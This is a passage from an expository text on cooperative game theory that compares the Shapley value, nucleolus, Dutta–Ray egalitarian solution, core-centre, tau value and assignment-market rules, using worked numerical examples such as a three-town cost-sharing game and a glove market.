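where the sum runs over all sets S of other players, including the empty set. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders before i, and the remaining players can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders afterwards, so the first bracket is the share of all orders in which i arrives to find exactly S. For A, the formula gives 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/3 × 120 = 55.

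Grabisch (2021), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, gives an equivalent description of the Shapley value. The number of players who arrive before i is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1, and every group of that size drawn from the other players is equally likely. The Shapley value is i's expected contribution to that group.

### Four axioms that leave one rule

Averaging over orders may look like only one of many ways to reward contribution. Shapley's main argument for it was that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions:

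- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition of the others receive the same pay.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the worths of two games are added together, coalition by coalition, each player's pay in the combined game is the sum of their pay in the two games.

(Shapley originally stated efficiency and the null-player condition as a single axiom, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records.)

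Splitting a game into simple pieces, called unanimity games, shows why these conditions leave only one rule. In a unanimity game, every coalition that contains all of a particular coalition T earns a fixed amount d, and every other coalition earns zero. Players outside T add nothing, so they receive nothing. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts, which by efficiency must be d/|T| each. The first three axioms therefore determine the division in every unanimity game.

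Every game is a sum of unanimity games, one for each coalition. The amount d for a coalition is called its Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of the coalition's worth that does not come from smaller coalitions inside it. A and B save 60 together and nothing alone, so their dividend is 60. The dividend of A and C is 30, and that of B and C is zero. All three towns together save 120, and the pairs' dividends add up to 90, so the dividend of the grand coalition is 30.

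Additivity then determines the division. A receives half of 60, half of 30 and a third of 30, which makes 55. B receives 30 + 10 = 40, and C receives 15 + 10 = 25. The same argument works for any game, including games with negative dividends.

All four axioms are necessary. If any one of them is dropped, a different rule satisfies the other three:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the others | Result in the three-town game |
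|---|---|---|
| Null player | Equal split | 40, 40, 40 |
| Symmetry | Contributions in one fixed order, here A, B, C | 0, 60, 60 |
| Additivity | Prenucleolus | 45, 45, 30 |
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 52.5, 37.5, 22.5 |

The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, averages a player's contributions over all coalitions instead of over all orders. In the three-town game it leaves 7.5 of the savings undistributed.

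### Is additivity a fairness principle?

Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition are easy to defend to the towns. Additivity is harder to defend. Grabisch calls it usual in mathematics but "not very natural" in cooperative game theory.

Its best practical justification concerns what counts as a single negotiation. Suppose the savings in the three-town game come from two contracts. Under a plant contract, A and B can save 60 and all three towns can save 90. Under a workshop contract, A and C can save 30, and B adds nothing. The towns could settle the contracts separately or together:

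| Rule | Plant | Workshop | Separate total | Settled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40, 40, 10 | 15, 0, 15 | 55, 40, 25 | 55, 40, 25 |
| Nucleolus | 37.5, 37.5, 15 | 15, 0, 15 | 52.5, 37.5, 30 | 45, 45, 30 |

Under the nucleolus, A would insist on separate talks and B on joint ones, because the choice changes each one's payoff by 7.50. Under the Shapley value, neither has anything to gain from this dispute.

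This is an advantage, but it concerns consistent accounting more than fairness. The equal split is additive too, yet it pays B 10 from a workshop to which B contributes nothing. Additivity also rules out giving a town less from one contract because it did well out of another, which an arbitrator might think fair.

Hart suggests reading additivity as a statement about averages. If a coin toss will decide which of two games is played, each player's value before the toss is the average of their values in the two games. This fits the idea of the value as an advance estimate, at least for players who care only about expected money. It is less persuasive as advice on dividing the proceeds, since a fair-minded arbitrator may care how a player fares in each game as well as on average.

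However, additivity does not have to apply to unrelated projects. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the value of a game even if they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames. A subgame is what remains when only some of the players take part. A town could therefore reject any link between its water and road contracts and still face the same argument for using the Shapley value for water.

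### Young's version without additivity

Peyton Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) does without the axiom. It requires instead that a player's pay not fall if the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. Hart, describing the version published in 1985, reports that a weaker condition is enough, namely that a player's pay depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

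The three-town game shows how this condition can replace additivity:

1. Suppose a project saves 30 if all three towns take part and nothing otherwise. The towns are interchangeable, so each gets 10.
2. In the plant contract, C adds 30 to A and B together and nothing to any smaller group, exactly as in the first project. C must therefore get 10 again. A and B are interchangeable and share the other 80, so each gets 40.
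3. In the three-town game, B adds 60 to A, nothing to C and 90 to the two of them. It adds the same amounts in the plant contract, so it must again get 40.
4. Now suppose A and C can save 30 and all three towns can save 60. By the same reasoning as in step 2, B gets 10 and the other two get 25 each. C adds the same amounts here as in the three-town game, so it gets 25 there too.
5. Efficiency leaves 55 for A.

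Young's general proof also removes the pieces of a game that do not include a given player, since these cannot affect that player's contributions. The null-player axiom follows as well, because a player who never adds anything has the same contributions as in a game where nobody can earn anything, and everyone receives zero in that game.

The nucleolus fails Young's condition because it gives C 10 in the first project and 15 in the plant contract, although C adds the same amounts in both.

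Young considered the condition only slightly stronger than requiring that null players get nothing. It is still a substantial moral claim, because it stops players from sharing in gains that others make without them. A and B can save 60 by themselves under the plant contract, but C must be paid the same as if A and B could save nothing. An egalitarian would reject this. Young's theorem is more useful for persuading someone who accepts payment by contribution but doubts that adding games together has anything to do with fairness.

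### Why the value of a convex game is stable

The six rows of the joining table are the corners of the core, with (120, 0, 0) appearing twice. The average of several core divisions is also in the core, because a coalition that receives at least its worth in each division receives at least its worth on average. The average of the six rows, (55, 40, 25), is therefore in the core.

The same argument works for every convex game, since every joining order then produces a core division. Grabisch also proves the converse, that a game is convex if every joining order produces a core division.

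In the 1965 memorandum that became the 1971 article *Cores of Convex Games*, Shapley describes the value as the centre of gravity of the core's corners. This is accurate only if each corner counts once for every order that produces it. Counting each of the pentagon's five corners once would give (42, 48, 30). A would get 13 less than the Shapley value because this count leaves out one of the two orders in which A arrives last.

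In convex games the Shapley value has a stronger property than membership of the core. Andreescu and Šunić (2009), in *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games*, proved that no player would receive more if a smaller coalition formed and also divided its worth by the Shapley value. If only A and B cooperated, they would get 30 each, and if only A and C cooperated, they would get 15 each. Each town receives more when all three cooperate.

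The proof compares joining orders. If we delete the absent players from an order, each remaining player finds fewer others on arrival, so in a convex game their contribution cannot rise. Their average contribution over all orders therefore cannot rise either. This means each member of a coalition receives at least their share of what the coalition could earn alone. Together the members receive at least that total, so the Shapley value is in the core.

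Not every rule that selects a core division has this property. Andreescu and Šunić give a convex game with four players in which the tau value, a compromise between each player's highest and lowest reasonable claims, lies in the core. One player gets about 1.64 but would get about 1.71 if the same rule were applied to a coalition of three. They concede that this need not break up the grand coalition, because the other two members of the smaller coalition would get less than they do now. The player who would gain might still try to have the fourth player excluded.

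### How far the result extends beyond convex games

Convexity is sufficient for the Shapley value to be in the core, but it is not necessary. *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* (Abe and Nakada, 2021) discusses a weaker sufficient condition, average convexity. It allows some members' contributions to fall as a coalition grows, as long as the sum of the original members' contributions does not fall.

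We can see the difference by raising the amount that A and B can save together and leaving the rest of the three-town game unchanged:

| A and B can save up to | What remains true |
|---|---|
| 90 | The game is convex |
| 105 | The game is average convex |
| 112.5 | The Shapley value is in the core |
| 120 | The core is nonempty |

The Shapley value falls outside the core when it gives C too much. Let x be the amount A and B can save on their own. C adds 120 − x to the pair, and no core division can give C more than that. The Shapley value gives C a third of this amount, plus 5 for the case where C arrives second, after A, and adds 30. This total exceeds 120 − x when C adds less than 7.5 to the pair. If A and B can save all 120 without C, the Shapley value still gives C 5, so A and B would do better to leave.

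Abe and Nakada also show that the Shapley value is in the core if and only if the game is a combination, with nonnegative weights, of certain simple games. Consequently, if two games each have their Shapley value in the core, so does their sum. This is easy to check directly, because adding the games adds both their payments and their core inequalities.

The Shapley value can be in the core even when returns diminish. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, models a landowner whose crop depends on the number of labourers. The landowner is equally likely to arrive at any place in the order, so the value gives the landowner the average of the harvests with zero labourers, one labourer, and so on up to all of them. Suppose one labourer produces a crop worth 60, two produce 90 and three produce 105. The landowner gets (0 + 60 + 90 + 105)/4 = 63.75 and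 each labourer gets 13.75. Each labourer's share is less than the 15 that the last labourer adds, and the division is in the core. But if the third labourer raised the crop only to 95, each would get 11.25 while the third added only 5. The division would then be outside the core, because the landowner and two labourers would do better without the third.

The Shapley value can even give players less than they could earn alone, as Peters (2015) notes in *Core, Shapley Value, and Weber Set*. If two people can earn 10 each alone but only 16 together, it gives them 8 each. This cannot happen if coalitions never lose by merging, because each player then adds at least what they could earn alone to any coalition they join.

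### Instability or harshness in the glove market

The glove market with one left glove and two right ones is an extreme case of diminishing returns. The left-glove owner adds 1 unless they arrive first, which happens in a third of the orders, so their value is 2/3. A right-glove owner adds 1 only if they arrive second, just after the left-glove owner, which happens in one of the six orders. The Shapley value is therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), while the only core division is (1, 0, 0).

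The Shapley value is an unstable way to divide the money. The left-glove owner and either right-glove owner together receive 5/6, but they could earn 1 by leaving. Competition between the two right-glove owners would then push their pay back towards zero.

The opposite reading is that the core gives the right-glove owners too little. Together they are as necessary as the left-glove owner, since no one can make a pair without at least one of them. This doesn't count in the core, which depends only on what each coalition can earn by itself, and two right gloves earn nothing. If the two owners agreed to sell only as a team, they would have as much bargaining power as the left-glove owner. An even split between the two sides would then give each right-glove owner 1/4, which is more than their Shapley value.

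Shapley made a similar argument about larger markets. If there is one more right glove than left gloves, the right-glove owners could persuade two of them to withdraw, which would make right gloves scarce and give their owners the advantage. The group would make one pair fewer than it could, but Shapley thought the threat credible enough to raise the price of right gloves. The Shapley value does not model such manoeuvres directly, but its calculation includes the coalitions that make them possible.

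The Shapley value also responds less abruptly than the core to small changes in the number of gloves. According to Shapley's calculations, a right-glove owner gets 0.34 when there are eight right gloves and seven left ones, and 0.61 when there are seven right gloves and eight left ones. In the core, the same change raises the owner's pay from 0 to 1.

The disagreement shrinks as markets grow, if the proportions stay the same. With twice as many right gloves as left ones, each right-glove owner's value changes as follows:

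| Left gloves | Right gloves | Value to a right-glove owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.099 |

In the limit it falls to zero, the competitive price. Hart describes a more general result by Wooders and Zame, in which the value nearly satisfies the core conditions if every player has enough near-substitutes.

In a small market, the Shapley value division is unlikely to last if the traders can freely make new offers and cannot bind one another to hold out for a higher price. If they can organise, or have already committed to trading as a group, a core division that gives the right-glove owners nothing is hard to defend as fair. The Shapley value is also a reasonable estimate of what owning a right glove is worth before anyone knows how the bargaining will go.

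### Weighted values and the whole core

The Shapley value distinguishes players only by their contributions. This may be inappropriate if one town has twice as many inhabitants as another, or if one partner put in more effort and the worths don't reflect it. Shapley therefore also proposed weighted values, which divide each Harsanyi dividend in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally.

If B has twice as many inhabitants as each of the other towns, and the towns use population as the weight, B gets two thirds of the 60 it produces with A and half of the 30 that requires all three towns. This gives B 55, A 42.5 and C 22.5. Averaging each town's contribution over joining orders with unequal probabilities gives the same result. The last town in an order is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, then the next-to-last is chosen from the remaining towns in the same way. A larger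 weight makes a town more likely to join late, which is an advantage in a convex game.

Weights can produce very different divisions of the same savings:

| Weights of A, B and C | Division |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 55, 40, 25 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.5, 55, 22.5 |
| 1, 1.36, 1.54 | 45, 45, 30 |
| 1, 1.23, 3.07 | 40, 40, 40 |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 0.6, 59.7, 59.7 |

The third row matches the nucleolus and the fourth matches the equal split, up to rounding. The last row is close to (0, 60, 60), the corner of the core where A receives nothing.

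Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1992 that in every game, each core division is a weighted Shapley value for some choice of weights. In a convex game, every weighted value is also in the core, so the core and the set of weighted values are identical. Reaching the edges of the core requires extending the definition slightly, so that some players have no weight when they share a dividend with players of higher priority.

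The theorem also applies to the glove market. Its two possible pairs each have a dividend of 1, and the grand coalition has a dividend of −1. If the left-glove owner has absolute priority, they receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is the core division. But the game is not convex, and equal weights lead outside the core. To test particular weights in such cases, *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values* (Skoda and Venel, 2023) adapts average convexity to a given set of weights and proves that any game that satisfies the adapted condition has the corresponding weighted value in its core.

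In a convex game, someone who already prefers a particular division in the core can always find weights to support it, so allowing any weights brings back the whole problem of choosing from the core. Weights help only if the players can justify them independently of the result. Population might justify them, at least if the towns agree that savings belong to inhabitants and not to municipalities. The weights of 1, 1.36 and 1.54 that reproduce the nucleolus don't correspond to any obvious fact about the three towns.

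## The most equal point and the central point of the core

Weighted Shapley values leave the choice within the core to whoever sets the weights. Another approach is to treat every division in the core as acceptable and choose one by its position there. An egalitarian would choose the most equal division, while someone seeking a compromise between the players' extreme claims would choose one near the middle.

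### Comparing unequal divisions

The equal split of the three-town game is in the core, so an egalitarian has an easy choice there. In many games the equal split is unstable, and we need a way to say which of two unequal divisions is more equal. The usual test is the Lorenz comparison, which Sudhölter and Peleg applied to the margins of coalitions. Here we apply it to the payments themselves, comparing what the poorest player gets, what the two poorest get together, and so on. (Some authors start from the richest player and look for lower sums. As *Egalitarian solution for games with discrete side payment* (2020) notes, this makes no difference to the results.)

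A division that dominates another can be reached from it by transfers from richer players to poorer ones, so it is more equal by almost any measure of inequality. But often neither of two divisions dominates the other. For example, the poorest player gets more in (20, 30, 70) than in (10, 50, 60), but the two poorest together get less, 50 instead of 60.

Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, imagine people who value equality as a social goal but act selfishly in their own affairs. These people agree on a rule before they know what anyone will be able to earn. If the rule always prescribed equal shares, some groups would leave, so the people look for as much equality as the groups will accept.

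### The Dutta–Ray algorithm

For convex games, Dutta and Ray find this division as follows:

1. Find the coalition with the highest average worth, v(S)/|S|. If several are tied, take the largest. Pay each member that average.
2. Set those players aside. For the remaining players, redefine the worth of each coalition as the amount it adds to the players already paid.
3. Repeat until everyone has been paid.

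In the three-town game, the average worth per town is 30 for AB, 15 for AC, 40 for all three towns and zero for every other coalition. The grand coalition has the highest average, so each town gets 40.

Now suppose A and B can save 90 together instead of 60. Their average is 45, which is more than the 40 each would get from an equal split, so they get 45 each. C gets the 30 it adds by joining them. The equal split would have given A and B only 80 together, so they would have left.

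The result is always in the core. Suppose the algorithm finishes in two steps, and let S₁ be the coalition it pays first. Any other coalition can be split into its members inside S₁ and its members outside. The inside members receive at least what they could earn together, because no coalition has a higher average than S₁. The second step pays the outside members at least what they would add to the whole of S₁, and by convexity this is at least what they add to the inside members. The coalition therefore receives at least its worth. Repeating the argument covers longer runs.

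Dutta and Ray also prove that this division Lorenz-dominates every other division in the core. In the modified three-town game, every core division gives A and B at least 90 together. The two largest shares therefore total at least 90, and the largest is at least 45. The division (45, 45, 30) meets both limits exactly, so no core division can be more equal. This is a strong result because the Lorenz comparison often fails to rank two divisions. In a convex game, egalitarians who disagree about how to measure inequality can still agree on which core division is best.

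The extra equality reduces the safety margin. At (45, 45, 30), A and B together receive exactly what they could save on their own, so they would lose nothing by leaving. The nucleolus and the Shapley value of the modified game are both (60, 45, 15), which gives them 15 more than that. Whenever the algorithm needs more than one step, the first coalition it assigns shares to also receives exactly what it could save on its own. If the engineers have slightly underestimated that amount, the coalition has a reason to leave.

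### Does the rule ignore contribution?

In the original three-town game, A belongs to every coalition that saves anything, but it gets the same amount as C. A and C would still get equal amounts if A and B could save nothing together, or if they could save 80. Someone who thinks players should be paid for what they contribute will object that the rule ignores most of the information in the game.

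The rule does take some account of contribution. Like any rule that selects a core division, it pays nothing to a player who adds nothing. Dutta and Ray's example of a worker-managed firm shows how far the rule can be from equal pay. Suppose four people can produce 100, 90, 40 and 30, and any group that sets up a firm has to pay a fixed cost of 20. The Shapley value charges each of them 5:

| Output | 100 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
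|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 95 | 85 | 35 | 25 |
| Dutta–Ray solution | 85 | 85 | 40 | 30 |

Under the Dutta–Ray solution, the two most productive members pay the whole cost and share what is left equally. They still earn more than twice as much as anyone else, because they could set up their own firm together.

In a second example, three people with different wealth but identical tastes pay taxes to fund a public good that costs 9. Each pays 3 under the Shapley value, while under the Dutta–Ray solution they pay 5, 3 and 1, with the richest paying the most. But the richest person would still pay only 5 if they were a hundred times richer, because they would be better off providing the good for themselves than paying a higher tax.

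The rule also equalises total wealth, not just the gains from cooperation. If the towns count C's private income of 100 as part of the game, the algorithm pays C 100 first, then gives A and B 60 each. C's share of the savings falls from 40 to zero, whereas under the Shapley value it would not change. An egalitarian who cares about how well off people end up may welcome this fall. But if the towns agreed only to share the savings, they should leave private incomes out of the game.

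Under the Dutta–Ray solution, a group that can earn more on its own must be paid more, but a contribution that gives nobody a credible reason to leave does not affect the division. I find this easier to defend when differences in worth come from luck. In the three-town game, A is valuable because it happens to lie close enough to both of the other towns to share a plant. If A had instead paid for the engineering studies that made the project possible, and the worths did not reflect this, the equal split would be much harder to justify.

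Measuring equality also requires choosing a unit, such as the town or the inhabitant. *Constrained Egalitarianism in a Simple Redistributive Model* extends Dutta and Ray's approach to cover proportionate equality. For example, if B has twice as many inhabitants as each of the other towns, equal savings per inhabitant would give (30, 60, 30), which is also in the core.

### Mixing equal division with the Shapley value

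Someone who values both equality and contribution might take a weighted average of the equal split and the Shapley value. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* derives such mixtures from a problem with joining orders. Suppose the towns actually joined one at a time, each receiving what it added on arrival. If the organisers invited B first, B would get nothing by accepting, but could expect 60 by letting another town go first and then accepting its next invitation. In a convex game, contributions grow as the coalition grows, so players have a reason to delay joining.

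The paper removes this incentive by paying part of each newcomer's contribution, in equal shares, to the players who have already joined. It uses the scheme that does this with the smallest change to the original payments, measured by the sum of squared changes. When the game has only two types of player, the average result is always a combination of the Shapley value and equal division, with weights determined by the calculation rather than chosen in advance. In the glove market with one left glove, the Shapley value gets a weight of 3/4 and the left-glove owner receives 7/12 of the total. If no payment may be negative, the weight falls to 13/23 and the owner receives 12/23.

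These mixtures are not always stable. In a convex game the Shapley value is in the core, so a mixture can leave the core only if equal division pays some coalition too little. For each such coalition S, the weight on the Shapley value must be at least

(v(S) − e(S)) / (φ(S) − e(S))

where e(S) is what S gets under equal division and φ(S) is what it gets under the Shapley value. The highest of these limits is the smallest weight that keeps the mixture in the core.

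In the original three-town game, equal division is stable, so every mixture is too. When A and B can save 90 together, equal division gives them 80 and the Shapley value gives them 105. The Shapley value therefore needs a weight of at least (90 − 80)/(105 − 80) = 40%. At 40%, the division is (48, 42, 30). C receives the same amount as in the Dutta–Ray solution, but A keeps some of its advantage over B.

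In the game where two players produce everything and a third adds nothing, the limit is 100%, so no weight on equal division is stable. The Dutta–Ray solution avoids this problem because it takes the core constraints into account from the start, and it gives the two productive players half each.

### Equality outside convex games

When the game is not convex, Dutta and Ray's approach can differ from choosing the most equal core division. They argue that a group that leaves is itself a small society and should follow the same egalitarian rule. A coalition can therefore object to a division only by proposing its own egalitarian division, which must leave none of its members worse off and at least one better off. This limits objections, so more divisions survive than in the core. Dutta and Ray prove that at most one of these divisions is egalitarian in their sense, but sometimes none is.

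In the glove market with one left glove, for example, a pair that leaves has to split its earnings equally, so the left-glove owner will refuse to leave if they already get more than half. Giving the owner 0.501 is more equal than giving them 0.51, but at exactly 0.5 a pair would object. There is no smallest number above one half, so there is no most equal division.

In other games the egalitarian division exists but lies outside the core. Dutta and Ray describe four players who can earn 2 together. Players 2 and 3 can earn 1.05 on their own, and players 3 and 4 can earn 1.9. The egalitarian division is (0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95), which gives players 2 and 3 a total of 1, less than they could earn by leaving. But if they left, they would have to split the 1.05 equally, and player 3 would get 0.525 instead of 0.95. If they could split it differently, both could gain by leaving.

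The core does not always have a single most equal division either. In another of Dutta and Ray's games, the core contains both (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5). The poorest player gets more in the second, but the richest player gets less in the first, so neither division dominates the other.

In *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework*, Vazirani (2024) proposes two ways to settle such cases. The leximin division maximizes the lowest payment, then the second lowest, and so on. The leximax division minimizes the highest payment, then the second highest, and so on. In this example, leximin chooses (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5) and leximax chooses (1, 2, 3, 4). Vazirani regards both as equitable, so an egalitarian still has to choose between them.

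### The core-centre

Another way to choose is to average all the stable divisions, giving each the same weight. Julio González Díaz and Estela Sánchez-Rodríguez introduced this average as the core-centre, which is the core's centre of gravity. In *Essays on Competition and Cooperation in Game Theoretical Models*, González Díaz contrasts its motivation with Dutta and Ray's, arguing that if the players have already made unequal efforts or investments, equality may not be fair and the aim should be impartiality between their interests.

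We can calculate the core-centre of the three-town game by starting with the whole triangle of divisions and removing the two tips that lie outside the core. The centre of a triangle is the average of its corners.

| Region | Area | Centre (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole triangle | 16/16 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Tip where B gets more than 90 | 1/16 | 10, 100, 10 |
| Tip where C gets more than 60 | 4/16 | 20, 20, 80 |

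The core has 11/16 of the area. We find its centre by multiplying the centres of the whole and the tips by their areas in sixteenths, subtracting the results for the tips from the result for the whole, and dividing by 11. For A, this gives (16 × 40 − 1 × 10 − 4 × 20)/11 = 50. The same calculation gives 460/11 ≈ 41.8 for B and 310/11 ≈ 28.2 for C. A gets the most because the tips we removed were regions where A got very little.

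González Díaz derives the core-centre from a condition called impartiality. A player's satisfaction with a proposed division is measured as their total loss across the core divisions that would pay them less, divided by their total gain across those that would pay them more. A division is impartial if this ratio is the same for all players.

The core-centre is the only division of v(N) that meets this condition. At the core-centre, every ratio is 1, because the amounts above and below an average cancel out. Any other division gives some player less than their average and another player more, so one ratio is below 1 and another is above 1. The condition explains the sense in which the core-centre is fair, but like the definition, it relies on the assumption that every stable division deserves equal weight.

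The core-centre also treats interchangeable players equally and gives nothing to a player who adds nothing. It changes continuously with the worths, but this is harder to prove than one might expect, because a shape's centre of gravity can jump when the shape collapses. A triangle of height 1 has its centre of gravity at height 1/3, however narrow its base. If the base shrinks to a point, the triangle becomes a line segment, whose centre is at height 1/2. González Díaz proves that the core-centre never jumps in this way. The sides of a core can move, but their directions are fixed, so a core cannot collapse like this triangle.

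### The tau value

Stef Tijs introduced the tau value in 1981. It gives each player an amount between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the amount the player adds by joining everyone else. The floor is the most the player can secure by staying alone, or by forming a coalition, giving every other member their ceiling and keeping the rest. Each player receives their floor plus a fraction of the gap between their floor and ceiling. The fraction is the same for everyone and is chosen so that the amounts add up to v(N).

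In a convex game, a player's floor is what it can earn alone. The three towns have floors of zero, and their ceilings of 120, 90 and 60 add up to 270. They have 120 to share, so each town gets four ninths (120/270) of its ceiling, which gives (53.3, 40, 26.7).

Tijs later showed that this rule follows from two conditions, together with dividing the whole of v(N). If every floor is zero, the players' shares must be proportional to their ceilings. Otherwise, the result must be the same whether the players apply the rule directly or first receive their floors and then apply it to what remains. These conditions are so close to the formula that they describe the compromise clearly but give little independent reason to accept it.

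Andreescu and Šunić note that the tau value can lie outside the core even when the game is convex. For example, suppose two players can together save 60 on one project and three others can together save 60 on an unrelated one. Every player is essential to their own project, so all five have a ceiling of 60 and a floor of zero. The tau value gives each of them 24, because the ceilings count the first project twice and the second three times. The pair gets 48 in total, less than the 60 it could save alone, so this division is outside the core. The Shapley value, the nucleolus, the core-centre and the Dutta–Ray solution all give 30 to each member of the pair and 20 to each of the other three.

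### Several different centres

The word "central" does not settle which of these rules to use. González Díaz reports that the tau value is itself a centre of gravity, this time of the edges of the set of divisions between the players' floors and ceilings (some edges may need to be counted more than once). In the three-town game, this set is the core. We can therefore obtain several rules from the same pentagon by deciding where to put the weight:

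| Where the weight lies | Centre (A, B, C) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the area | 50, 41.8, 28.2 | Core-centre |
| Evenly along the edges | 53.3, 40, 26.7 | Tau value |
| At the corners, once for each joining order | 55, 40, 25 | Shapley value |
| At the corners, once each | 42, 48, 30 | None of the rules considered here |

The nucleolus, (45, 45, 30), is another kind of centre, based on distances from the sides of the core.

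These differences can matter even when the core is only a line segment. González Díaz discusses a game from Maschler and colleagues in which four players earn 2 together and any three earn 1. The pair of players 1 and 3 earns 0.5, the pair of players 2 and 4 earns nothing, and every other pair earns 1. The core runs from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75). Its midpoint, the core-centre, gives 0.625 each to players 1 and 3 and 0.375 each to players 2 and 4. The nucleolus gives everyone 0.5, while the Shapley value gives players 1 and 3 about 0.54 each.

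The core-centre would be a natural forecast if every stable division were equally likely. But the definition of the core does not imply this, and real negotiators may favour particular points, such as equal splits. Centrality seems more convincing as a principle of fairness when the players have clear and opposite interests, as buyers and sellers do.

### Buyers and sellers

In an assignment market, each seller has one object and each buyer wants at most one. The worth of a buyer–seller pair is their gain from trade, and the worth of a larger coalition is the highest total its members can achieve by pairing up. Shapley and Shubik showed that the core of such a market is never empty, and that only individual pairs need to be checked for stability. In a core division, each trading pair shares its own gain, and anyone who does not trade gets nothing.

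Suppose there are two buyers and two sellers, and every buyer–seller pair is worth 12, so the market produces 24 in total. In the core, each of the four possible pairs must receive at least 12, and the total is only enough for each to receive exactly 12, so both sellers get the same amount and both buyers get the same amount. If one seller received 7 and the other 5, the buyer paying 7 could offer the other seller 6, and both would be better off. The core is therefore a line segment. At one end each buyer gets 12 and each seller gets nothing, and at the other end the reverse is true.

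Every assignment market has one extreme core division at which every buyer receives the full amount they add to the market, and another at which every seller does. Atay, Bahel and Solymosi (2022), in *Matching markets with middlemen under transferable utility*, credit Gabrielle Demange and Herman Leonard with proving this. In most games the players cannot all receive the full amount they add, but here all the buyers can, because the money comes out of the sellers' shares. Atay and colleagues show that when middlemen can arrange trades, there may be no core division that is best for all the middlemen at once.

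The fair-division point, which Gerald Thompson proposed in 1981, is the midpoint between the two extremes. In the market with four traders, it gives everyone 6. The midpoint is always in the core, and in assignment markets it coincides with the tau value. It can still change abruptly when a trader enters, because the extremes can. If a third identical seller enters the market, one seller must go without a trade, and competition drives what each seller gets to zero. At the fair-division point, each buyer then gets 12 instead of 6.

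The most equal point of a core can differ from its central point. Suppose one seller faces two buyers, and a trade would be worth 12 with the first buyer or 24 with the second. In the core, the second buyer gets the object and the first gets nothing. The seller must get at least 12, since the first buyer would otherwise make a better offer. The core therefore runs from 12 each for the seller and the second buyer to 24 for the seller and nothing for the second buyer. The most equal division is 12 each, while the fair-division point, midway between the two extremes, gives the seller 18 and the second buyer 6.

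Vazirani calls the two extremes, in a sense, the least fair divisions in the core and says it is unclear what fairness properties a mixture of them has. In this market, however, the most equal division is one of the extremes. An extreme is unfair only by comparison with what the other side might have received, and centrality depends on that kind of comparison while equality does not.

### When payment for contribution is stable in a market

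The Shapley value of the market with one seller gives the seller 14, the second buyer 8 and the first buyer 2. The first buyer does not trade, but their presence helps the seller get a better price. This division is outside the core because the seller and the second buyer together receive 22 but could make 24 without the first buyer.

Van den Brink, Núñez and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling marginalism with the core in two-sided markets with money*, ask when such conflicts disappear. They assume equal numbers of buyers and sellers, which is no real restriction, since one can add traders whose trades are worth nothing. They use two conditions on the pairs that trade in the best overall matching:

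- Dominant diagonal: no trader could produce a larger gain with a different partner.
- Doubly dominant diagonal: take any pair that trades, and any other buyer and seller. The total gain from these two pairs would not rise if they exchanged partners.

The paper proves that the Banzhaf value is in the core if and only if both conditions hold. This is surprising because the amounts the Banzhaf value assigns to the players can add up to more than there is to share. In one of the paper's examples, they add up to 12.25 in a market that produces 11.

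The proof depends on what a trading pair adds to other coalitions. Because the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, the two partners' payments sum to the average amount they add when they join a coalition together. They always add at least the gain from their own trade, since they can trade with each other and leave everyone else's trades unchanged. A core division must pay them exactly that gain, so the Banzhaf value can be in the core only if the pair never adds more than that to any coalition, which the two conditions guarantee.

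Hoffmann and Sudhölter showed in 2007 that the same conditions are enough to put the Shapley value in the core, but they are not necessary. The Shapley value gives different weights to coalitions of different sizes, so the argument about averages does not apply. A market with a stable Banzhaf value therefore always has a stable Shapley value, but the reverse is not true.

Even when all these values are stable, they can disagree. The Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the fair-division point coincide if both conditions hold and the market is symmetric, meaning that buyer 1 and seller 2 could gain as much together as buyer 2 and seller 1, and likewise for every other such pair. This is true when all four pairs are worth 12. Now suppose that buyer 2 and seller 1 can no longer trade with each other, while the other three pairs are still worth 12. Buyer 1 and seller 2 each have a choice of partners,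 and the other two traders do not:

| Rule | Buyer 1 | Seller 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-division point | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Banzhaf value | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Core-centre | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

All four divisions are in the core. The fair-division point doesn't reward traders for having a choice of partners, because the two extremes of the core have not moved. The core-centre rewards them most, because many of the newly stable divisions favour them. Van den Brink and colleagues make a similar criticism of the fair-division point, using a market in which a buyer and a seller trade for a gain of 5 and only the seller has another possible partner. The fair-division point still gives each of them 2.5, although someone who cares about contribution would give the seller more.

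The paper also considers a way of paying traders for their contributions that is stable more often. This method measures what each buyer adds to groups of other buyers when all the sellers are present, and what each seller adds to groups of other sellers when all the buyers are present. It averages these contributions as the Shapley value does, then pays each trader half of their average. If the dominant diagonal condition holds, each trader adds exactly the gain from their own trade. Trading partners then split their gain equally, which is the fair-division point. The paper proves that this condition is also necessary for the division to remain stable whatever share of the total goes to the buyers' side. The condition fails whenever a trader could produce a larger gain with someone else's partner, as the first buyer could in the market with one seller.

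## Leaving the choice to bargaining or to the market

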